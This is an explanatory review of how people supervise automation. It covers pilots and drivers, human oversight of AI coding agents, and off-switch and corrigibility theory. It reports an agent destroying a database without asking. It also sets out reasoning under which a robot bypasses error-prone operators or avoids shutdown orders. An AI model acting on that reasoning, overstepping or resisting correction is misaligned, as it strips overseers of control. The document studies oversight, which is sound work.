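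The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, or VNAV, the function that controls altitude and speed along a programmed route. Many pilots could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they could not tell what it would do next. A controller had told one crew to cruise at a lower altitude than planned, but they did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where the descent should have begun. By the time the crew started the descent themselves, the speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots, and the computer then put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

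Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In 54 reports, the computer had rejected an entry, often because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software that expected different formats. Pilots also said the "Invalid Entry" message did not help them find the correct entry.

Six pilots reported being unable to leave approach mode, in which the autopilot follows the radio beams to the runway. In one case, a controller suddenly told the crew to stop descending and turn left. The crew tried the buttons for holding altitude and selecting a heading, but neither mode would engage, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems. Like the crew at Nagoya, they chose sensible buttons that did nothing in that mode, but they had time to find one that worked.

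Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in a simulator, and saw the same difficulties late in the course. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal take-off, but not be able to work out what they would do if the crew abandoned the take-off. This makes it less likely that the survey reflected only the complaints of a few dissatisfied pilots.

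In a later study, *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (1997), Woods and Sarter collected surprises reported by Airbus A320 pilots to find out whether a more autonomous aircraft caused similar trouble. Such reports help identify the kinds of surprise that occur, but not how often they occur.

### How often it happens

For *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) collected 200 completed questionnaires from airline pilots in the Netherlands, recruited through the pilots' association, websites and briefings before flights. The questionnaire asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" They estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise in every hundred flights.

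Few of these surprises were serious. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) analysed the same survey and found that fewer than 10% had put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one pilot reported damage. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, adapted the Dutch questionnaire to ask specifically about mode confusion. In June 2021, 145 pilots responded, 81% of whom flew the Boeing 737. They reported an average of 2.01 events in the previous year. A third reported none, and about half reported one to three. The average is approximate because the pilots chose from ranges such as "1 to 3". It is lower than the Dutch figure, as expected if mode confusion is only one source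 of surprise, but the samples also differed in country and aircraft.

VNAV again came out worst, with its three submodes at the top of the list of modes that had confused or surprised pilots. Albano and colleagues suggest that this may be because the system can switch submodes during descent. In VNAV PTH, the aircraft follows the calculated descent path. If an unexpected tailwind pushes it more than 150 feet off that path and it cannot return without gaining too much speed, the system switches to VNAV SPD and abandons the path. The crew then has to get the aircraft back to the right height at one of the busiest times of the flight.

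When asked which phase of flight was most prone to mode confusion, 36% of the Brazilian pilots chose the approach, 23% the go-around and 22% the descent, while none chose cruise. These are opinions, but incident reports show a similar pattern. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined 234 reports of surprises that US airline crews sent to a confidential reporting system in 2012. Arrival and approach accounted for 55% and cruise for 13%, although cruise usually takes up much more of a flight. Two thirds of the surprises whose origin they could determine began with a pilot's mistake in operating the automation. In about half of those, the pilot was trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control. Simpler arrival procedures might therefore prevent some surprises without changes to the aircraft.

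### The surprises nobody reports

The surveys and the incident reports disagree about who notices that something is wrong:

| Who or what noticed | De Boer and Dekker | Albano and colleagues | Trippe and Mauro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot answering | 89% | 81% | Crew noticed first in 78% |
| The other pilot | 5% | 17% | Included above |
| An alert | 7% | 1% | Not counted separately |
| Air traffic control | 0% | 0% | First, or at the same time as the crew, in 20% |

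In 63% of the reports where the aircraft had gone off course, controllers noticed before the pilots did. This is partly because pilots have more reason to file a report once a controller has pointed out a deviation. The Dutch survey had the opposite bias, since a pilot who remembers exclaiming "What is it doing now?" has, almost by definition, noticed the surprise. Neither method will detect an aircraft that drifts slightly off its path and returns before anyone notices. The estimate of three a year therefore covers only the surprises pilots notice and remember, and the automation must depart from their intentions more often than that.

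This matters for De Boer and Dekker's main argument. They used the survey to compare two theories. One is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other is that pilots continually fit what they see to what they expect, and are surprised when the mismatch grows too large. De Boer and Dekker count the 89% as evidence for the second theory, because complacent pilots should need an alarm or a colleague to alert them. But complacent pilots who noticed nothing would have had no surprise to report.

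Their evidence about trust is better. Of the pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the system at all, whereas the first theory predicts a sharp fall after even one bad experience. The evidence about causes is harder to interpret. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases. De Boer and Dekker inferred that these pilots had misunderstood a working system, since aircraft systems rarely fail. This is plausible, and would mean that most of the surprises came from automation working as designed, but nobody checked the aircraft. De Boer and Dekker also played down complacency, which pilots mentioned in 38 cases. They report this as 12%, apparently of all the causes mentioned, but it is 21% of the 180 surprises.

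### What pilots do next

Pilots often override automation that surprises them by redirecting it, without turning it off. In the reports that Trippe and Mauro could classify, 45% of crews switched to manual control and 55% used some level of automation to recover. Of the crews who were surprised while using VNAV, 42% took manual control, 32% resolved the problem and stayed in VNAV, and 22% switched to the simpler panel where pilots dial in a heading, speed or altitude directly. Sarter and Woods had noticed the same habit among their pilots, who thought of the panel as a separate system to which they could "escape" when programming the computer became too complicated or took too long. But pilots often lose track of which targets the system is following when they move between levels of automation.

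Pilots can usually recover without knowing why the surprise happened, and many do not know. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave airline pilots short accounts of a properly working system that had surprised its crew, and asked for the cause. They used 178 of the questionnaires. The table shows the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable:

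| What the aircraft did | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam it was meant to join, after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude during a level-off | 49% |
| Did not turn just after take-off when the pilot selected a heading | 48% |
| Did not join the approach after a change of runway | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits on a correctly programmed VNAV descent | 21% |

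The first case is easy to imagine because a pilot flying by hand could also overshoot the radio beam. The last two depend on calculations inside the flight management computer that pilots cannot see. Half the pilots could not explain the second case, even though it is close to the problem that Degani and colleagues found with their composite machine.

Flying experience made no measurable difference to these answers, but in the Dutch and Brazilian surveys, experienced pilots reported fewer surprises. Perhaps they have learned which functions to avoid, or have seen the odd behaviour so often that it no longer surprises them, even though they cannot explain it. Either would help on routine flights, but an unfamiliar situation could still surprise them.

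### Drivers who share control with the car

Many cars can now steer and control their speed, but the driver must still watch the road. Surveys suggest that some drivers misunderstand this. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, reported on a survey of about 600 regular users of three such systems. Of these, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. None of the cars could drive itself, so these drivers were wrong about what the system could do, which is a different mistake from thinking that it is on when it is off.

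The second mistake is harder to count. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, recorded her experiences with a Tesla Model S for six months and reported in 2017 that they included mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. One driver's diary shows that this happens in ordinary driving, but not how often.

Cameras and recorders in people's own cars give a fuller account of when drivers take over. Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 21 Teslas whose drivers used Autopilot for about a third of their miles. In 2019 they concluded from the moments when drivers disengaged Autopilot that the drivers were staying alert enough to deal with difficult situations. Those moments would leave out cases where a driver should have taken over but did not, and was lucky. Everyday driving also has no fixed point at which everyone must react, so researchers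 usually measure takeover times in simulators.

### How people supervise a coding agent

AI developers can log every approval and interruption instead of relying on people's memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to access its models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude classify them.

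At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in.

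Most interruptions do not seem to have been emergencies. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. The published list has no separate entry for stopping a dangerous action, though the list is incomplete.

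The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 11% of cases it stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting. Such questions can prevent a conflict with the user's intent, but only if the model recognises that it is unsure. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion was harmless and did not ask. Anthropic accepts that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

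### Why delegation and interruption rise together

A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one. With automatic approval there is nothing to refuse, so the user has to interrupt the agent instead. Interruptions can therefore become more frequent even if the user objects no more often than before.

Turns may also get longer as users gain experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a prompt from a novice set off about five actions and a prompt from an expert about twelve. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would interrupt about once per 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%, about once per 133. The agent would do more between interruptions even though experienced users interrupt a larger share of turns.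 This is only an illustration, because the expertise study rated how well people knew the task, while the earlier study counted their sessions.

Anthropic interprets the rise as a sign that experienced users stop checking every step and instead actively monitor the work as a whole, stepping in when it matters. It acknowledges other explanations, including that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still went uninterrupted. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, as Claude Code became more successful at their hardest tasks. A good supervisor might well interrupt a better agent less, so the interruption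 rate alone is a poor measure of attention.

Later data support part of Anthropic's interpretation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of requests to take a particular action. The expertise study similarly found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. People evidently supervise the direction of the work, but there is much less sign that they check individual commands.

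Most of the commands were probably safe, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Also, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission requests, so any supervision in that mode must have taken another form. The expertise study offers some evidence that users did supervise in other ways. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected it, so the study was likely to find that experts were good at steering.

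### Actions that should have been stopped

Effective monitoring matters most for actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions on Anthropic's public API, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file, so the share of jobs with an irreversible step could be considerably higher. Claude classified the actions using only the surrounding text, so some classifications may be wrong.

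Anthropic also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of these actions, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Its checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Even an accurate count would not show whether the person was paying attention.

Ordinary logs record the actions users stopped, but counting the ones they missed requires knowing which actions they should have stopped. To measure this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

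The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Lemkin or Crane. They were also approving commands one at a time, so the result is strong evidence against relying on an approval step but only indirect evidence about experienced users who let the agent run and watch it. No one has published a figure for how many dangerous commands those users would catch.

Anthropic had a product to promote, as the same article announces that "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action, would become the default for many Claude Code users from 14 August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among these, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of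 sessions in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. As more users move to auto mode, the logs will contain fewer human decisions, and a fall in refusals will no longer mean that users object less.

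## Experiments on people: noticing a mode change and taking back control

Experiments can measure how many unwanted actions people let through, which usage logs cannot. The researchers cause the unwanted action themselves, so they can record who noticed it, how long each person took and what they did next. Most of these experiments have put airline pilots or car drivers in simulators, and a few recent ones have had people supervise AI agents.

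### Do pilots look at the mode display?

A Boeing 747-400 shows its active modes on the main flight display. When a mode changes, a green box appears around the new one for ten seconds. Many airlines train pilots to notice each change and say it aloud, so that both pilots know which mode is active.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye tracking to find out how 20 pilots monitored this display. The pilots worked for two US airlines and flew only the 747-400, and half were captains. Each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter in the other seat. The researchers introduced difficulties including a late runway change, new altitude and speed limits, instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed route, and the loss of the radio signal that guides the final descent (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*).

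The pilots often did not look at the display after a mode changed. Mumaw, Billman and Feary, in *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the figures:

| How the mode changed | Changes not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the new mode | 34% |
| By itself, as the pilot would expect | 31% |
| By itself, less expectedly | 40% |

Pilots checked their own mode selections no more reliably than they checked mode changes made by the automation. A pilot who presses a button to override the automation and does not look afterward cannot tell whether the new mode has engaged.

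An experiment by Björklund and colleagues (2006) had similar results. Six crews flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London twice, and the modes changed 521 times. The researchers had usable eye-tracking data for 418 of these changes, and the pilots did not look at 40% of those within 20 seconds. The pilots called out only 146 changes, and for 114 of those they spoke before looking at the display. In those cases they were probably announcing the mode they expected, which would not have helped them catch a wrong one.

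Eye tracking can both undercount and overcount the changes pilots notice. Pilots may notice a change in their peripheral vision, and Mumaw and colleagues question whether the equipment is precise enough to assign a glance to such a small part of a display. But these problems are unlikely to explain a third of all changes.

A second pilot does not necessarily watch what the first neglects. Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked much less at the instrument showing the aircraft's attitude and more than twice as much at the one showing its route. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted the same way, although the crew would have covered more if the pilots had divided the instruments between them.

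Pilots who miss the mode display may still notice the aircraft behaving oddly, but this can take too long. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, asked 12 airline pilots to fly approaches in a mode that holds a chosen descent angle. During one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the aircraft to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, and it began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 did not detect this until the aircraft was well off its intended path.

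### Looking without understanding

Three times in the 747 experiment, the researchers made the display show a mode that was wrong for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. This gave the 20 pilots a total of 60 chances to notice. The eye tracker recorded a pilot looking at the wrong mode on 31 of them, but a pilot said it was wrong only once.

In another event, which had consequences for the flight, the researchers got the cruising aircraft into VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the current altitude. In this mode the aircraft does not begin its programmed descent unless the pilot first changes to VNAV PTH. Four of the 20 pilots did so. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that nine of the other 16 had looked at "VNAV ALT" and done nothing about it. The remaining seven either never looked or had a failed recording.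 Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and could not explain why it had not descended.

A pilot may look at a word without taking it in, or read it without knowing what it implies. Mumaw and Billman give the Spanair 5022 accident as an example of the first failure. The crew visually checked the flaps before take-off and did not see that the setting was wrong. Mumaw and Billman regard the right control action as the best evidence of awareness, because a pilot is unlikely to take it without having seen and understood the problem.

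In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 drivers supervise a self-steering car on a test track. The car steered very reliably for half an hour, then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object, even though they were looking towards it. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but did not prevent these crashes. The drivers who crashed apparently expected the car to avoid the object.

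Some operators understand that they must intervene but do not know how. Sarter and Woods tested this in a 1993 experiment with 20 pilots in a Boeing 737-300 trainer, 14 of whom had experience flying the aircraft. Before take-off, they asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots left this step out. When the researchers asked them specifically about the autothrottle, three realised their mistake and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand "just in case". The pilot in Tahiti lost control of an engine by doing this. One of the four who answered correctly did not know why the step was necessary.

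The same pilots had to explain how they would leave approach mode if a controller suddenly told them to turn and change altitude. There were three ways to do this, but only three pilots knew them all, and seven knew none. Six thought pressing the approach button again would work. A collision warning would leave little time to try different buttons.

Sarter and Woods also switched off the signal for the final descent. Some symbols disappeared from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at the main display. The researchers did not measure these delays precisely. They concluded that making something disappear may be a poor way to warn people.

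### How long drivers take to respond

In most driving experiments the car signals the driver to take over, so the driver does not have to discover that something is wrong. The researchers measure the time from the signal to the driver's response. Some count the first braking or steering as the response and others count the moment the automation switches off, which makes their results hard to compare.

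In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers, such as those before a planned motorway exit. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they observed 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. Drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. The median was about 4.5 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when reading a magazine. In an earlier review of urgent takeovers, the same researchers had found a median of 2.5 seconds, with some drivers taking up to 15.

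Eriksson and Stanton object to designing for the mean or median driver, which much of the research had come to do. A car that allows six seconds for a takeover would give about half of the distracted drivers in their experiment too little time. At 70 miles per hour, it would travel about 190 metres in six seconds and more than 800 metres before the slowest driver responded.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Takeover time averaged about 2.7 seconds across experimental conditions, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request to take over included a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or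 doing something that required looking away from the road.

These times end before the driver is fully in control. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) studied drivers who had been absorbed in another task. It took seven to eight seconds for 90% of them to switch off the automation, but 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have looked at a mirror and the speedometer. A driver who changes lane after switching off the automation but before checking the mirror doesn't know what is behind. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

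Urgency therefore makes people act sooner without helping them understand the traffic sooner, and takeover time measures only how soon they act. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may be acting with a poorer understanding of the traffic than one who takes six.

### What slows people down

**Attention elsewhere** is the best-supported cause, because researchers can add or remove a distraction and measure the effect. Eriksson and Stanton had the same drivers take over with and without a second task, and the task made their responses slower and more variable. Automation can also draw attention away even without a second task. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues had airline pilots fly a full flight simulator at different levels of automation. At high levels, the pilots flew more accurately and with less effort, but spent less time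 looking at important flight instruments.

People can also stop paying attention while still looking at the display. Mumaw and Billman cite research in which people got worse at a monitoring task within 15 minutes. They also cite Casner and Schooler, who found that pilots' minds wander from the flight to things like holidays and family. Pilots could suppress this to some extent when they expected a short, important period of monitoring, but that doesn't help when a surprise comes at a time nobody thought important.

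The evidence that **a wrong mental model** causes failures is mostly indirect. The researchers in the 747 experiment tested the pilots' knowledge after the flight and found gaps that would explain their inaction, but the experiment did not vary that knowledge. To isolate its effect, someone would have to teach one group the full rules and another a simplified version, then surprise both in the same way. The inference is still strong for VNAV ALT, because pilots who had seen the mode were surprised by what it does.

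Startle is a reflex that follows a sudden, intense stimulus, whereas surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what happens. Researchers in Toulouse tested the two separately and together on 45 people doing several cockpit-like tasks at once. One group heard a loud noise that they had been told to expect. A second saw the colours on the screen suddenly reverse, and a third had both at once without warning. Surprise alone made people sweat slightly more but did not affect their performance. The noise alone made them worse at following radio instructions, and the combination also made them worse at keeping a cursor on target.

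That experiment is good evidence that startle disrupts people for several seconds, but weaker evidence that surprise is harmless. The participants could carry on with the same tasks without working out why the colours had reversed, whereas a pilot whose aircraft will not descend has to work out why. The differences between the groups were also less clear than the changes within them. On the radio task, only the combined group did significantly worse than the group that was surprised but not startled.

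**Loss of practice** is harder to test, because no airline would stop a random half of its pilots from flying by hand for several years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their handling of the controls was still mostly sound, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of where they were and recognising a failed instrument. This is consistent with skills fading through disuse, but the researchers could not compare the pilots' performance with their own performance years earlier.

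### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, had already combined several of these causes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator to do the tasks they do not know how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it cannot handle a situation.

Bainbridge argued that the better an automated system works, the harder it is for a person to monitor it and to take over. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice at controlling the process. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than routine work. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process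 is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Ironically, the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge argues from experience and known psychology, and her essay reports no experiment. Later experiments support some of her claims better than others. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers several tasks at once and automated the monitoring of an engine display. People missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied from one period to the next. This supports Bainbridge's claim about watching,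 although the experiment compared constant reliability with varying reliability. The evidence that skills fade is weaker, and includes the study of the 16 pilots. No experiment has followed the whole sequence from years of reliable automation to a failed takeover.

This does not mean that less reliable automation would be safer overall. A system that often fails keeps its operator alert and practiced, but it also gives the operator more chances to make mistakes.

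### Supervising an AI agent

Experiments with AI agents have mostly measured whether people make the right decision, and seldom how fast they make it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. People and the agent did well together when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary during the execution. But people were easily misled by plans that looked plausible and were wrong. The 747 pilots who read "VNAV ALT" and saw nothing wrong had a similar problem. In both cases people had the information in front of them, but they could see the error only if they knew what should have been there.

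Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied agents operating websites that contained 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as a preselected extra charge. Agents often failed to recognise these tricks, and sometimes recognised them but finished the task anyway. People supervising an agent avoided more of the tricks than the agent did alone. However, supervision was tiring, and people tended to focus on one part of the screen and miss others.

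In Anthropic's experiment, the largest of these, most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command. The agent stopped and waited for an answer, so they did not have to notice the request. They also did not have to find the right control. They failed at understanding or deciding, as did most pilots who looked at a false mode.

Refusals became rarer as a session went on, which looks like the decline in monitoring that Bainbridge described. But the testers who saw the most requests may have differed from the rest, for example by approving requests faster. Researchers could attribute the whole decline to repetition only if they randomized how many harmless requests each tester saw first.

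### An action that takes nine seconds

The measured times can be applied to an agent like the one at PocketOS, which destroyed a database in nine seconds. Suppose that, unlike at PocketOS, an interrupt works at any point during those nine seconds, and that the supervisor is doing other work and glances at the agent's screen every 30 seconds. This is not especially careless, since Dehais and colleagues (2017) found that some airline pilots went more than 30 seconds without looking at one of their main instruments, even during an approach and go-around.

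If the supervisor needs *r* seconds to stop the action after glancing at it, they must glance within its first 9 − *r* seconds. When the action starts at a random moment, the chance of this is (9 − *r*) / 30.

| Time from glance to stop | Source of the figure | Chance of stopping the action |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | Average in the 129 driving studies | 21% |
| 6 seconds | Median for distracted drivers without an emergency | 10% |
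| 25.7 seconds | Slowest driver without an emergency | 0% |

These chances assume that the supervisor recognises the danger at once. If only 13.6% of supervisors do, as in Anthropic's experiment, the chances fall from 21% to about 3% and from 10% to a little over 1%. The numbers come from different people doing different tasks, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. It overstates the supervisor's chances in one respect, because a driver who hears a request already knows what to do, whereas the supervisor must first read and interpret a command.

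An alarm at the start of the action would remove the time spent waiting for the operator to look. An average driver would then respond with 6.3 seconds to spare and a distracted driver with three, but the slowest driver would still be almost 17 seconds late. The harness could sound this alarm only if it could detect that the action might be harmful. In that case, it could also hold the action until someone approved it, which would remove the time limit. That person might still approve a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did even though they could take as long as they wanted.

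### From the simulator to real use

People in an experiment know that something is likely to happen. The 747 pilots faced about ten awkward events in an hour, while De Boer and Dekker estimated that airline pilots notice about three surprises a year. To test the effect of this expectation, Landman and colleagues (2017) had airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, once when they knew it was coming and once when they did not. The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected. Drivers who had already been through one takeover responded faster, which suggests that expectation biases those results too.

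The bias strengthens the result for missed mode changes. The pilots knew that researchers were observing them and tracking their eyes, so they had reason to be alert, but they still left a third of the changes unchecked. They would probably check fewer on an ordinary flight. This reasoning doesn't extend to the false modes, because a pilot may reasonably ignore an odd label in a simulator if the aircraft seems to be flying normally.

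Measured takeover times could be too long or too short. Drivers may respond less urgently in a simulator because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people driving a Tesla on a public motorway. The road drivers generally took control faster, but the pattern of response times was similar in both settings. This supports using a simulator to compare conditions, but not to set the exact number of seconds a car should allow. The road drivers also knew they were in a study and had been asked to respond to prompts, so the comparison cannot show how people behave after months of uneventful commuting.

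The same gap affects the experiments with agents. Paid testers may assume that the researchers would not let anything terrible happen, which could make them refuse less often than people do in real work. A developer who has used an agent every day for a year has more to lose, but has also seen it behave well thousands of times.

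## Theory and tests: whether an AI model accepts being overridden

An agent may carry on with a dangerous action even when a supervisor notices it in time and types a clear instruction to stop. An out-of-band stop avoids this problem, but people also correct agents through ordinary messages, which work only if the model reads and follows them. Before anyone could test whether today's agents accept correction, theorists studied when a machine would have reason to do so.

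### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can take a particular action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. If the robot is off, the outcome is worth 0 to the person.

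Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by waiting even though it thinks the action is probably good, because the person knows whether it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

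The result depends on the person using judgement to decide whether to switch the robot off. If lightning turned the robot off half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 1, because lightning would stop good and bad actions equally often.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 - 10*e*. When *e* is above 0.4, this is less than 2, the value of acting without asking, so the robot does better by not asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot does better by waiting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 95% sure would bypass anyone who erred more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

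If the person wrongly stops good actions with probability *f* and misses bad ones with probability *m*, waiting is worth 6(1 - *f*) - 4*m* to the robot. If the person approves everything (*f* = 0, *m* = 1), waiting is worth 2, the same as acting alone. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they never refused a good one, waiting would be worth about 2.5. In this game, a supervisor who misses bad actions but never stops good ones therefore gives the robot no reason to bypass supervision, but one who often stops good actions may. The game also assumes no penalty for delay. With Anthropic's testers, a penalty above about 0.5 would make acting alone the better choice.

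### A machine that is sure of the wrong goal

The probabilities in this example are the robot's beliefs, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit in its restatement of the game, and they may be false. A robot that believes its operator errs half the time will value waiting at 1 and act alone, even if the operator is nearly always right.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programming error can have the same effect. In its example, an action is worth either 2 or -50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates the two values as 2 and 54. This robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but it calculates a positive value in both cases, so an order to shut down cannot change its choice. In 5% of games,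 the robot has the error and the action is harmful. The average loss from these cases is 2.5 per game, more than the 2 that the person can gain at best.

Programming the robot to shut down whenever the person orders it to makes the game worth playing again, with an average value of 0.9. But Carey found that the faulty robot would then avoid situations where the person could give the order, if it had another route to its goal. A large reward for shutting down removes the incentive to avoid the order, but it also leads robots with the correct goal to shut down. Carey also tried giving the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have earned by continuing. Whether this worked depended on whether the robot lost slightly more or slightly less by detouring around the button than it gained.

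*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagreed about whether a robot should be ready to overrule its operator. Milli and colleagues had defended this readiness in 2017 by proving that a robot with correct beliefs does at least as well on average when it departs from orders as when it obeys them. They also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model of the person predicts the orders it received. Carey replied that operators would still be unable to correct the robot for any error the check did not cover.

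Carey's argument is stronger for emergencies, because operators most need an override when part of the design is wrong in a way nobody foresaw. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify than on all of the robot's beliefs. Khan's gate for agent actions follows the same principle.

### What a machine learns from being interrupted

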